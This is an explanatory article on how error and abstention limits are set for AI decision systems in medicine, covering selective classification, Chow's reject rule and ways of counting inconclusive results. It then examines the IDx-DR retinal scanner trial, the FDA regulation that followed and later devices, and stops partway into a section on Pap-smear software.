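# How regulators set acceptable error and abstention rates for AI in medicine, credit and law

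## Error, abstention and coverage: how the limits work

Software now makes or prepares decisions that doctors, loan officers and lawyers used to make. It looks for disease in photographs of the eye, scores credit applicants, and picks out the documents that one side in a lawsuit must give the other. Every such system is sometimes wrong. Many can also decline to decide, because an image is blurred or a case falls between two answers, and then someone repeats the test or takes over the case. A regulator, a court, a professional body or the company that built the software therefore has to decide how often the system may be wrong and how often it may decline. Some of the resulting rules include a number, but many specify only the quantity to measure.

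The limits on error and abstention depend on each other, because a system that abstains on its hardest cases makes fewer mistakes on the rest. Engineers first worked this out for machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) described a reader with a separate rejection channel for characters too worn or noisy to identify. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) called the subject "selective classification" and set out its central trade-off between how many cases a system decides and how often it gets them wrong.

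### One test, 1,000 patients

Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have a disease, so 100 have it and 900 do not, and each takes a test that always gives an answer. Identifying who has the disease requires a reference standard, the judgement or test that counts as the truth. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, close to what a retinal scanner for diabetic eye disease achieved in its US trial.

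| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 87 | 90 | 177 |
| Test negative | 13 | 810 | 823 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 87 of 100. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 810 of 900. The test misses 13 patients and raises 90 false alarms, so its overall error rate is 103 in 1,000, or 10.3%. Predictive value is the chance that a given result is right, which is what the patient wants to know. Here, 87 of 177 positive results are right (49%), as are 810 of 823 negative results (98.4%).

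In a population where 1% have the disease, 10,000 people again include 100 patients, and the same test again finds 87 of them. But it also gives false positives for 990 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 87 of the 1,077 positive results, about 8%, are correct. The predictive value of a negative result rises to 99.9%. Because predictive value depends on who is tested as well as on the software, a limit on it also restricts whom the deployer may test.

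The overall error rate is even more misleading here. In the second population, the test is wrong in about 10% of cases, while calling everyone healthy would be wrong in 1%. This is why medical rules usually require both sensitivity and specificity. Requiring only one does not help much either. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Targeted test evaluation* that if a test has an adjustable cut-off, a developer can reach any sensitivity by moving the cut-off and letting specificity fall. According to the FDA guidance, both figures can also change with the kinds of patients in a study, and leaving out difficult patients makes the device look better than it is.

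### What abstaining buys

Suppose the same system gives no answer for the 100 patients it is least sure about. The figures below are invented, but hard cases commonly account for a disproportionate share of the errors.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No decision | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Test negative | 5 | 770 | 775 |

The system now decides 900 of the 1,000 cases itself, so its coverage (the share of all cases it decides) is 90%. It gets 50 of those 900 wrong, which makes the selective error rate (the error rate among decided cases) 5.6%, down from 10.3%. The same 50 errors are 5.0% of all 1,000 patients. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator includes the declined cases.

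Most systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and someone must choose the cut-off score below which the system abstains. Each cut-off gives a coverage and a selective error rate, and plotting these pairs for a range of cut-offs produces a risk-coverage curve. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured this curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. With no abstentions, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They then set a series of error limits, and their method used half of the test pictures to choose a cut-off for each limit and the other half to check it.

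| Error limit requested | Error measured among decided cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

The first reductions in error require fewer abstentions than later ones. Lowering the error rate from 6.5% to 4.9% means abstaining on four cases in a hundred, while lowering it from 1.5% to 0.9% means abstaining on another six. The method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the true error rate on the cases the system answers will stay under the stated bound, provided new pictures come from the same source as the old ones.

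A system can easily meet a limit on error alone without being useful. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a system can always reach zero error by rejecting every case. They also prove that for some common types of classifier, requiring zero error can in the worst case force the system to reject everything. Some studies therefore compare error at fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on software that answers scientific questions, does so at 80% and 90% coverage.

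The curve falls more steeply when the confidence score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In another of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, on a harder set of images, two ways of scoring confidence gave error rates of about 10% and more than 20% at the same 60% coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In the example above, the invented system's 100 abstentions removed 53 of the 103 errors. Ideal ranking would have removed 100, leaving three errors among 900 decisions. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to cases that nobody could decide from the data given, weak models, bad ranking, small samples, and conditions in use that differ from those in testing. Developers can fix some of these problems, but better software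 cannot resolve the cases that are undecidable from the data.

### Chow's rule

The curve displays the options without picking one. Chow's way of picking was to put a price on each outcome. Let $C_e$ be the cost of a wrong decision, $C_a$ the cost of an abstention, and $p$ the chance that the system's best answer to a given case is right. Deciding the case costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. Abstaining costs $C_a$ for certain. Deciding is worthwhile when

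$$(1-p)\,C_e \le C_a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

If an error does 20 times as much harm as an abstention, the system should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right. If an error does five times as much harm, the cut-off drops to 80%. If the two are equally harmful, the cut-off drops to zero and the system should always guess. Tests that give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" create this incentive for language models.

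Errors are rarely all equally harmful. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 50, a false alarm as 5 and a referral to a doctor as 1. The system should then clear a patient only if the chance of disease is below 2%, since a 2% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 1. It should declare disease only if the chance is above 80%, since a 20% chance of a false alarm is also an expected loss of 1. It should refer everyone in between. The general rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give this rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* and credit it to a second article by Chow, from 1970.

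Regulators seldom write numerical penalties for errors and abstentions into rules, and these penalties are often hard to set. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and abstentions are measured in different units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. A rule can instead cap the selective error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) formalizes both options. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which decides cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, declines those above it, and may choose at random for those exactly at it. A regulator who caps errors at 2% therefore also implicitly sets a penalty for abstentions relative to errors, and it may be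 worth working out that penalty before adopting the rule.

Chow's rule also makes several assumptions. It treats every abstention as equally costly, though the hundredth referral of the day may wait much longer than the first. The person who receives the case can also make errors, and $C_a$ should include them. The assumption that fails most often is that $p$ is the real chance of being right, because software supplies a score that may differ from it. A system is calibrated if its scores match its record, so that 95% of the cases it marks as 95% certain turn out right. Suppose an overconfident system is right in only 85% of those cases. If an error costs 20 and a referral costs 1, each such decision costs 3 on average, three times as much as the referral it avoided.

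*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's analysis assumes the probabilities are fully known, which is usually not the case in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate cut-off for each category. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), however, a system with a cut-off of 80% only has to establish whether the probability for a case is above or below 80%, so it would treat a case at 88% the same as one at 96%.

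Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and fixing one may not change the other. The usual fix for calibration rescales the scores without changing their order, and Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little for the risk-coverage curve. It can still matter a lot to a deployer whose procedure relies on a score of 95% meaning a 95% chance of being correct. A deployer who instead finds the cut-off by experiment, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, needs a good ranking and fresh test data, but doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities.

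### Three ways to count an abstention

A study of a system that abstains has to put the undecided cases somewhere. The researchers can leave them out, count them as errors, or count them as referrals, meaning that the patient goes on to a doctor just as a patient with a positive result would. The 100 undecided patients in the example above give these results:

| Undecided cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
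|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80 of 85 (94.1%) | 770 of 815 (94.5%) |
| Counted as errors | 80 of 100 (80.0%) | 770 of 900 (85.6%) |
| Counted as referrals | 95 of 100 (95.0%) | 770 of 900 (85.6%) |

If the system must reach 85% on both measures, the same software tested on the same patients passes easily when the undecided cases are left out, fails on sensitivity when they count as errors, and narrowly passes when they count as referrals.

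Real studies show equally large changes in accuracy when inconclusive results are counted differently. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) recalculated the results of a CT scan for bladder cancer in 747 patients. The scan was inconclusive in 111 of them, ten of whom had cancer. Without those 111, sensitivity was 94%, specificity was 100%, and 99% of positive results were correct. But the scan was meant to replace camera examination of the bladder, which patients with inconclusive scans would still have needed. Counting those scans as positive for that reason lowered specificity to 83% and the share of positive results that were correct to 58%, but barely changed sensitivity.

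A 2025 study of heart scans, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, reports an overall accuracy of 85% in patients awaiting a new heart valve. That figure covers only the scans that doctors could read. They could not read the scans of 28 of the 95 patients, and seven of those 28 turned out to have obstructed arteries. If the unreadable scans were counted as failures, about 60% of the results would be correct.

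Of the three ways to handle undecided cases, leaving them out is the hardest to defend, but it has been common. Shinkins and colleagues pooled reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported their inconclusive and missing results. The FDA guidance calls it inappropriate to discard equivocal results and suggests calculating each accuracy measure twice, once with those results counted as positive and once as negative. The guidance is non-binding, so a developer may propose another method. The strictest method is to count every undecided case as an error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this method, which radiologists call "intention to diagnose", to guard against overestimating accuracy. It scores an undecided patient as a missed case if they have the disease and as a false alarm if they don't.

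The strict count can be unfair to a system whose abstentions work as intended, since a referral that reaches a competent doctor the same afternoon is not much of a failure. But if the patient never turns up for the appointment, the referral may amount to a missed diagnosis, and counting it as a catch overstates the system's performance. The right count therefore depends on what happens after the abstention and on the reason for it. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lung scans that patients break off. Stopping because of claustrophobia reveals nothing about the lungs, but a patient who stops because of shortness of breath may well be ill, and a study could reasonably count that as a positive result. The paper describes six strategies for such events and recommends that researchers choose one for each type of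 event before the study starts, because each choice changes the quantity that the study estimates. A developer who chose after seeing the results could pick the table row that passes.

### Goals, bounds and the rule of three

A performance goal is a minimum result fixed before a study begins. Because a study tests only a sample, its result can beat the goal by chance. In the FDA guidance's worked example, a test detects a condition in 44 of the 51 patients who have it, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%, and the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere in that range. Korevaar and colleagues want the lower end of a study's confidence interval, the confidence bound, to clear the goal for both sensitivity and specificity.

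This test is much harder to pass than it looks, because the 1,000 patients in the first example include only 100 with the disease. Finding 87 of them gives an interval from about 79% to 92%, so the study cannot establish a sensitivity of 85%, or even 80%. The system that narrowly passed when abstentions were counted as referrals now fails as well, since the lower bound on 770 of 900 is about 83%. It still passes if abstentions are left out. Korevaar and colleagues describe a real comparison of rules for diagnosing bacterial sore throat in children. One rule exceeded the 85% goal on both measures, but its lower bounds fell short. The researchers rejected it but acknowledged that a larger sample might have changed the verdict.

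When a study finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance that all $n$ are correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest plausible $p$, which is about $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 cases. With no errors in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing a rate under 1% takes 300 error-free cases, and one error among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The rule is deliberately conservative, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events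 have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the conservatism.

To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of sick patients, a study needs 300 sick patients for whom the system gave a decision, with no misses. That means enrolling about 3,000 people if prevalence is 10%, or about 30,000 if it is 1%. The study needs more people if the system abstains on some sick patients.

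### Where the number comes from

The number in a limit usually comes from weighing costs, from how well people perform, from an earlier product, or from the size of study that somebody can afford.

The sore-throat study set its limits by weighing missed infections against unnecessary antibiotics. Some of the children had a streptococcal infection, which calls for antibiotics, and the rest had viruses, which antibiotics don't treat. Experts did not want to miss infections that could spread or cause complications, and several thought a diagnostic strategy should catch at least 80% to 90% of them. The researchers settled on 85%. In a group of 100 children with 35 infected, that means about 30 justified prescriptions. The researchers wanted no more than 40 prescriptions in all, against a baseline of at least 60. That left about ten for the 65 uninfected children, a specificity of about 85%. Because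 the study laid out these steps, readers who disagree with the result can identify the judgement they dispute. Committees make similar judgements but show less of the arithmetic. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission* reports that a World Health Organization meeting in April 2014 asked for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a tuberculosis screening test. The higher requirement for sensitivity presumably reflects a view that missing a contagious patient is worse than sending a healthy one for a second test.

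A limit based on human performance is easy to explain, since the software must do at least as well as the professional whose work it takes over. But setting that limit requires measuring the professionals against the same reference standard as the software, and counting their requests for a second opinion in the same way as its abstentions. Where no independent truth exists, studies often use concordance, the rate at which a reviewing professional agrees with the system. The FDA guidance notes that two tests can agree and both be wrong. It reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard and has developers report "percent agreement" otherwise.

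Regulators can also set the limit by comparison with an earlier product. When a new device is compared with an older one, which the FDA calls a predicate, instead of a reference standard, the agency's guidance asks for sufficient agreement between the two devices. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* lists the other common design, non-inferiority, in which the new test must be no worse than the old one, in practice within a margin agreed beforehand. Comparing products avoids the need to decide what level of performance is good enough, but it also carries forward the first product's faults. Losses can also accumulate. If each generation may be two points worse than the last, five generations could lose ten points.

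Money also limits the goal a sponsor can propose. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that if the true sensitivity were 92% and the goal 85%, the sore-throat study would have needed 179 infected children, which at 35% prevalence means enrolling about 511. The same calculation with a goal of 90% gives roughly 1,770 infected children and an enrolment of about 5,000. A sponsor with funds for 600 children can propose 85% but cannot realistically propose 90%, whatever the experts would prefer.

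## A retinal scanner that diagnoses without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR checks for the disease in primary care clinics. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and software returns a result without a doctor interpreting the pictures. The FDA authorized the system in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), has since renamed it LumineticsCore,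 according to the company's *Indications for Use*.

IDx-DR has three outputs. "More than mild retinopathy detected" means that the patient should see an eye specialist, and "not detected" means they should be tested again in 12 months. The third, "insufficient image quality", is an abstention. It comes from a separate algorithm that runs before any diagnosis and checks focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. A patient with clear photographs therefore gets a yes or a no, even if the case is close to the cut-off.

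### The 2017 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care clinics between January and July 2017. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To keep the company away from the results, one contractor locked the software before the trial and held its outputs until the data were final. Another monitored and audited the clinics. The camera operators were existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training.

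The reference standard was based on much better images than the software received. At the same visit, a professional photographer widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows how thick the retina is. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. A patient counted as diseased if the worse eye had reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or had swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina.

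Of the 900 people, 892 completed all the procedures, and 819 had both a grading from the reading centre and a result from the software.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. About 73% of the positive results were right, as were 96% of the negative ones. The last two figures depend on who was in the trial. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases, and about 24% of the final group had the disease. At a prevalence of 12%, which a later trial found without such recruitment, only about 53% of the software's positive results would be right.

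An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same photographs as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues say sensitivity fell to 87% partly because the reference standard was stronger, and partly because the photographers were novices and the patients less selected. The stronger standard still missed some disease. OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the readers had spotted it in only six of them from the photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. Its sensitivity was 85.9% when the definition of disease included the scan results.

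Most of the 25 patients the software missed had milder disease. It flagged everyone at severity level 43 or above, and 37 of the 38 people whose condition threatened their sight. These figures cover only diabetic retinopathy. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. IDx-DR's label carries a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma, so missing glaucoma does not count as an error.

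### What the 85% threshold meant

The FDA's decision summary, which the medical-device firm Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives performance thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. It describes them as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The trial's results beat both, but the lower confidence bound on sensitivity was 81.9%, so the trial did not show with the usual confidence that true sensitivity was above 85%.

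According to the statistical plan in the trial paper, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5% to succeed. These were the null hypotheses, and the test allowed at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance levels the designers used to calculate how many patients they needed.

| | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Result | Lower bound |
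|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 86.9% |

The paper blurs this distinction. Elsewhere it calls 85% and 82.5% "superiority endpoints" and reports that the system exceeded them, using estimates of 87.2% and 90.7% from a statistical model that allowed for the extra recruitment. As defined earlier, the performance goals were 75% and 77.5%, and the trial's results were well above both.

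The planned sample size supports this reading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease. With that many, a system whose true sensitivity is 85% has about an 85% chance of rejecting a null hypothesis of 75%, which matches the power they specified. If the true sensitivity were 87.4%, showing that it exceeds 85% with the same power would require roughly 1,900 patients with the disease, nearly ten times as many as this trial had. "Anticipated enrollment numbers" probably refers to this requirement.

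The "regulatory requirements" are harder to trace. The FDA had no regulation for this type of device in 2017 and created one when it authorized IDx-DR. IDx and the FDA seem to have negotiated the numbers. IDx's researchers designed the study with FDA input on the endpoints and statistical tests, and Medicine Iowa, the University of Iowa's medical magazine, mentions years of discussions between the company and the agency. Neither the trial paper nor the FDA summary explains why 75% would be good enough. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same severity scale. The 75% goal is just above the highest of these figures, but the researchers cite them to put their result in context and don't present them as the source of the goal.

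The summary is clearer about why the FDA could tolerate some errors. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so if the software misses a case, the next screening may catch it. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should be having every year anyway. The first argument assumes that patients come back, but many people with diabetes don't keep to the recommended schedule. On the other hand, some patients tested in a primary care clinic would otherwise have had no eye examination.

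### Counting the people without a result

The headline figures leave out everyone for whom the software gave no result. By the FDA's count, 38 people with a grading from the reading centre still had insufficient image quality after every permitted attempt, and ten of them had the disease. The three ways of counting abstentions give these results:

| The 38 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
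| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as errors | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 649 (85.7%) |
| Counted as referrals | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 649 (85.7%) |

On the strict count, sensitivity drops below 85%, so the company could no longer have reported a figure above that level. The lower confidence bound is about 77%, still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out, so the trial would have passed on any of the three counts.

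The label supports counting these patients as referrals, because it says the clinic should always retest a patient with no result immediately or refer them to an eye care provider. It also warns that a patient who still gets no result after having their pupils dilated may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract. The trial partly supports this warning. Of the 73 people who lacked either a software result or a grading, 35 had lenses that were clouded or that the graders could not assess, compared with 85 of the 819 others. Many people with clouded lenses would benefit from seeing an eye doctor whether or not they have retinopathy. But the referral count is only right if all ten patients with the disease go to an eye care provider.

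The FDA summary also gives a "worst case" sensitivity of 80.7%, which accounts for a different group, the people whose images the reading centre had not graded. Without a grading, nobody knew whether the software's answers were right. Abràmoff and colleagues count 40 such people and assume that every missing grading would have contradicted the software. The FDA counts 35 and assumes that all of them had the disease. Both report 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which the researchers note still rules out the null hypothesis.

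The number of abstentions also varies between documents. The trial paper lists 33, and the FDA's 2018 summary lists 38. A later FDA summary for an updated version of the software, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, lists 31 for the same trial.

| | People with a grading | No result | Of whom diseased | Share with a result | Sensitivity, abstentions as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial paper, 2018 | 852 | 33 | 10 | 96.1% | 83.2% |
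| FDA summary, 2018 | 857 | 38 | 10 | 95.6% | 83.2% |
| FDA summary, 2022 | 850 | 31 | 5 | 96.4% | 85.2% |

The developers call the share of people with a result imageability. It is a form of coverage that leaves people without a reference grading out of the denominator. The 2018 summary refers to 857 people with a grading but calculates imageability as 819 of 852, or 96.1%. The difference hardly affects imageability. Strict sensitivity, however, is below 85% if ten of the undecided patients had the disease and above 85% if five did. The 2022 analysis used only people whose images were still available, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 85% and counted abstentions as errors, whether the system passed would have depended on the records of five people.

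### How coverage depends on the clinic

Medicine Iowa quotes Abràmoff as arguing that imageability becomes very important once a system makes diagnoses without human oversight. A specialist who gets a blurred photograph can examine the eye another way. Primary care clinic staff usually can't, so an abstention leaves the patient without an answer that day.

IDx-DR reached 96% imageability through a long procedure. The operator made up to three attempts and, if the pictures were still too poor, gave the patient eye drops, waited up to 30 minutes for the pupils to widen, and made up to three more. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops. According to the 2022 summary, 533 of 850 patients (63%) would have had a result from the first set of pictures alone. With the same software and patients, the abstention rate therefore fell from 37% at the first attempt to about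 4% at the end. A clinic that stopped before the eye drops would have had no result for roughly a quarter of these patients.

A trial's ungradable rate is thus a poor guide to routine use unless the clinic follows the same steps. A busy clinic may not have a spare half hour for the drops to work, and a clinic with older patients will see more cataracts. Digital Diagnostics also lists groups who should not take the test, including pregnant women and anyone with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct. These people need some other examination, but they do not count as abstentions because nobody photographs them.

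The closest thing to a minimum for coverage was a target in the company's plan for testing its training programme. According to the FDA's 2018 summary, novice operators had to capture four good photographs from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure. The trial easily exceeded that target, but the target applied to the company's test and does not bind the clinics that use the product. At 80% coverage, one patient in five would leave without a result, instead of one in 25.

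The 2022 update shows how a small change in abstentions can affect a comparison. The company had replaced the algorithm that judges image quality and ran the new version on the stored photographs from the 2017 trial. This time the three primary endpoints were sensitivity, specificity and coverage, which was called "diagnosability". The new version gave no result for ten more patients than the old one.

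| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 31 of 850 (3.6%) | 41 of 850 (4.8%) |
| Sensitivity, abstentions left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity, abstentions left out | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity, abstentions as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Specificity, abstentions as errors | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version looks slightly better on both measures when abstentions are left out, and slightly worse on both when they are counted as errors. The differences are well within the margin of chance, and the FDA found the two versions substantially equivalent. The summary includes results calculated both ways, but it doesn't give a minimum required diagnosability.

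### A regulation without a minimum

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through De Novo, a route for devices that have no earlier equivalent, and created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added the rules for this category to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 886.1100. These rules bind every company that wants to sell such a device in the United States.

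Under the regulation, a company must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with a confidence interval for each. It must test the device under the conditions of intended use and measure how much the results vary between operators and between cameras. If it takes several samples from one patient, such as two eyes, it must justify treating them as independent. It must also provide a training programme and a protocol for deciding which software changes could affect safety or effectiveness. The regulation sets no minimum value for any of these measures. It does not list imageability, although the company must evaluate performance "across the range of available device outcomes", which could include a result of insufficient quality.

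The thresholds of 85% and 82.5%, and the lower null hypotheses, therefore applied only to one company's trial. Leaving numbers out of the regulation has some advantages, because the category covers retinal diseases in general, and a sensible limit for a slow disease with a yearly check could be far too loose for one that causes blindness within weeks. The disadvantage is that each company works out its own goals with the agency, and outsiders may learn of them only from a summary published after the decision, if at all.

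The instruction to retest or refer patients without a result comes from IDx-DR's label. The regulation requires only a general warning that advising patients to get follow-up care is critical. After clearance, the maker must report harm linked to the device under the FDA's general rules, and must make a new submission if it changes the software beyond the limits in its protocol. But the retinal regulation does not require anyone to record how often the device abstains in ordinary clinics, or how many of the patients it refers are ever seen. False negatives are hard to notice because a patient with a negative result has no reason to see a specialist until the next screening.

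### Goals for later devices

Later devices reached the market by being compared with an earlier one. The table gives 95% confidence bounds in brackets, and each lower bound had to exceed the goal.

| Device and year | Goals for sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity | Specificity | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | 75% and 77.5% | 87.4% (81.9%) | 89.5% (86.9%) | 96.1% |
| EyeArt, 2020 | None stated | 92.9% (87.1%) | 85.6% (82.2%) | 96.8% |
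| AEYE-DS, 2022, one photograph per eye | 82% and 87% | 93.0% (83.3%) | 91.4% (88.2%) | 99.1% |
| AEYE-DS, 2022, two photographs per eye | 82% and 87% | 94.7% (85.6%) | 88.6% (85.2%) | 99.1% |
| AEYE-DS, 2024, handheld camera, study 1 | None stated | 92% (79%) | 94% (90%) | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, 2024, handheld camera, study 2 | None stated | 93% (80%) | 89% (85%) | 99% |

Eyenuk's EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye, and its summary counts eyes instead of patients. The figures in the table come from the largest of four groups, at primary care clinics that could recruit extra high-risk patients. The software flagged 92 of the 99 gradable diseased eyes. It could not grade another five diseased eyes, and counting those as misses lowers sensitivity to 88.5%. The summary reports such figures under the heading "considering ungradables". Counting by eye makes comparison with IDx-DR difficult,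 since a patient with one unreadable eye and one diseased eye will get a referral anyway.

AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, faced a stricter test than IDx-DR did. AEYE Health's *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), the trial protocol, requires the lower confidence bounds to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. IDx-DR's lower bounds were 81.9% and 86.9%, so it would have narrowly missed both goals. AEYE Health probably set its goals by rounding these figures, but this is an inference, because much of the statistical section in the published protocol is blacked out. The published version dates from November 2021, the last month of enrolment, so it does not by itself prove that the goals were set before the study began.

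The main test used one photograph of each eye, and AEYE-DS passed it narrowly. The protocol called for at least 66 patients with the disease, but the final analysis included 57, and the software detected 53 of them. If it had missed one more, the lower bound on sensitivity would have fallen to about 81%, below the goal. The protocol excludes patients without a result from the main analysis and counts them as errors in a second analysis.

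With two photographs of each eye, the device missed its specificity goal. The lower bound was 85.2% against a goal of 87%. AEYE Health openly acknowledged this in the summary it filed with the FDA, which Innolitics reproduces. The company argued that the lower specificity was acceptable and involved no risks, because more patients would have an unnecessary eye examination but the device would not miss patients with the disease. The claim about missed patients is too strong, since the device missed three of the 57 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 94.7%. A fairer defence is that the second photograph found one more diseased patient and caused 11 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which is plausible for a disease that can cause blindness, though one additional patient is very little evidence.

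The study still counted as a success despite the missed goal, because the protocol had made the two-photograph test a secondary endpoint. The FDA cleared the device in November 2022, with instructions that allow clinics to use either one or two photographs per eye.

In April 2024, the FDA (2024) also cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. The summary describes two new studies but gives no performance goals for them. The lower bounds on sensitivity were 79% in the first study and 80% in the second, or 77% in the second when the reference standard included OCT scans. Neither study would have met the 82% goal from 2022. The measured sensitivities were almost the same as before, but each study had only about 40 patients with the disease.

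## Software that signs off normal Pap smears and chest X-rays

AutoPap, which reads Pap smears, and ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, abstain on most of their cases, whereas IDx-DR abstains only when a photograph is poor. Each of the two closes a case without a human reader if the slide or film is very likely normal, and passes everything else to staff. Because the software never declares a case abnormal on its own, its only possible error is to close a case that it should have passed on. Sensitivity here is the share of abnormal cases that it passes on, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it closes.

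The FDA limited AutoPap to signing off 25% of the slides it processes. ChestLink's developer instead aims for a very high sensitivity, and the share of X-rays the software signs off depends on that target.

### How AutoPap got its 25%

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. A laboratory technician examines the slide under a microscope for cancer or precancerous changes and can easily miss a few abnormal cells among many thousands. An FDA advisory panel noted in August 1995 that the false negative rate averaged 25%, according to Clinica's *Cervical cytology readers reduce false negatives*. The few studies that avoided the bias of following up mainly women with positive smears suggest that the true rate was closer to 50%.

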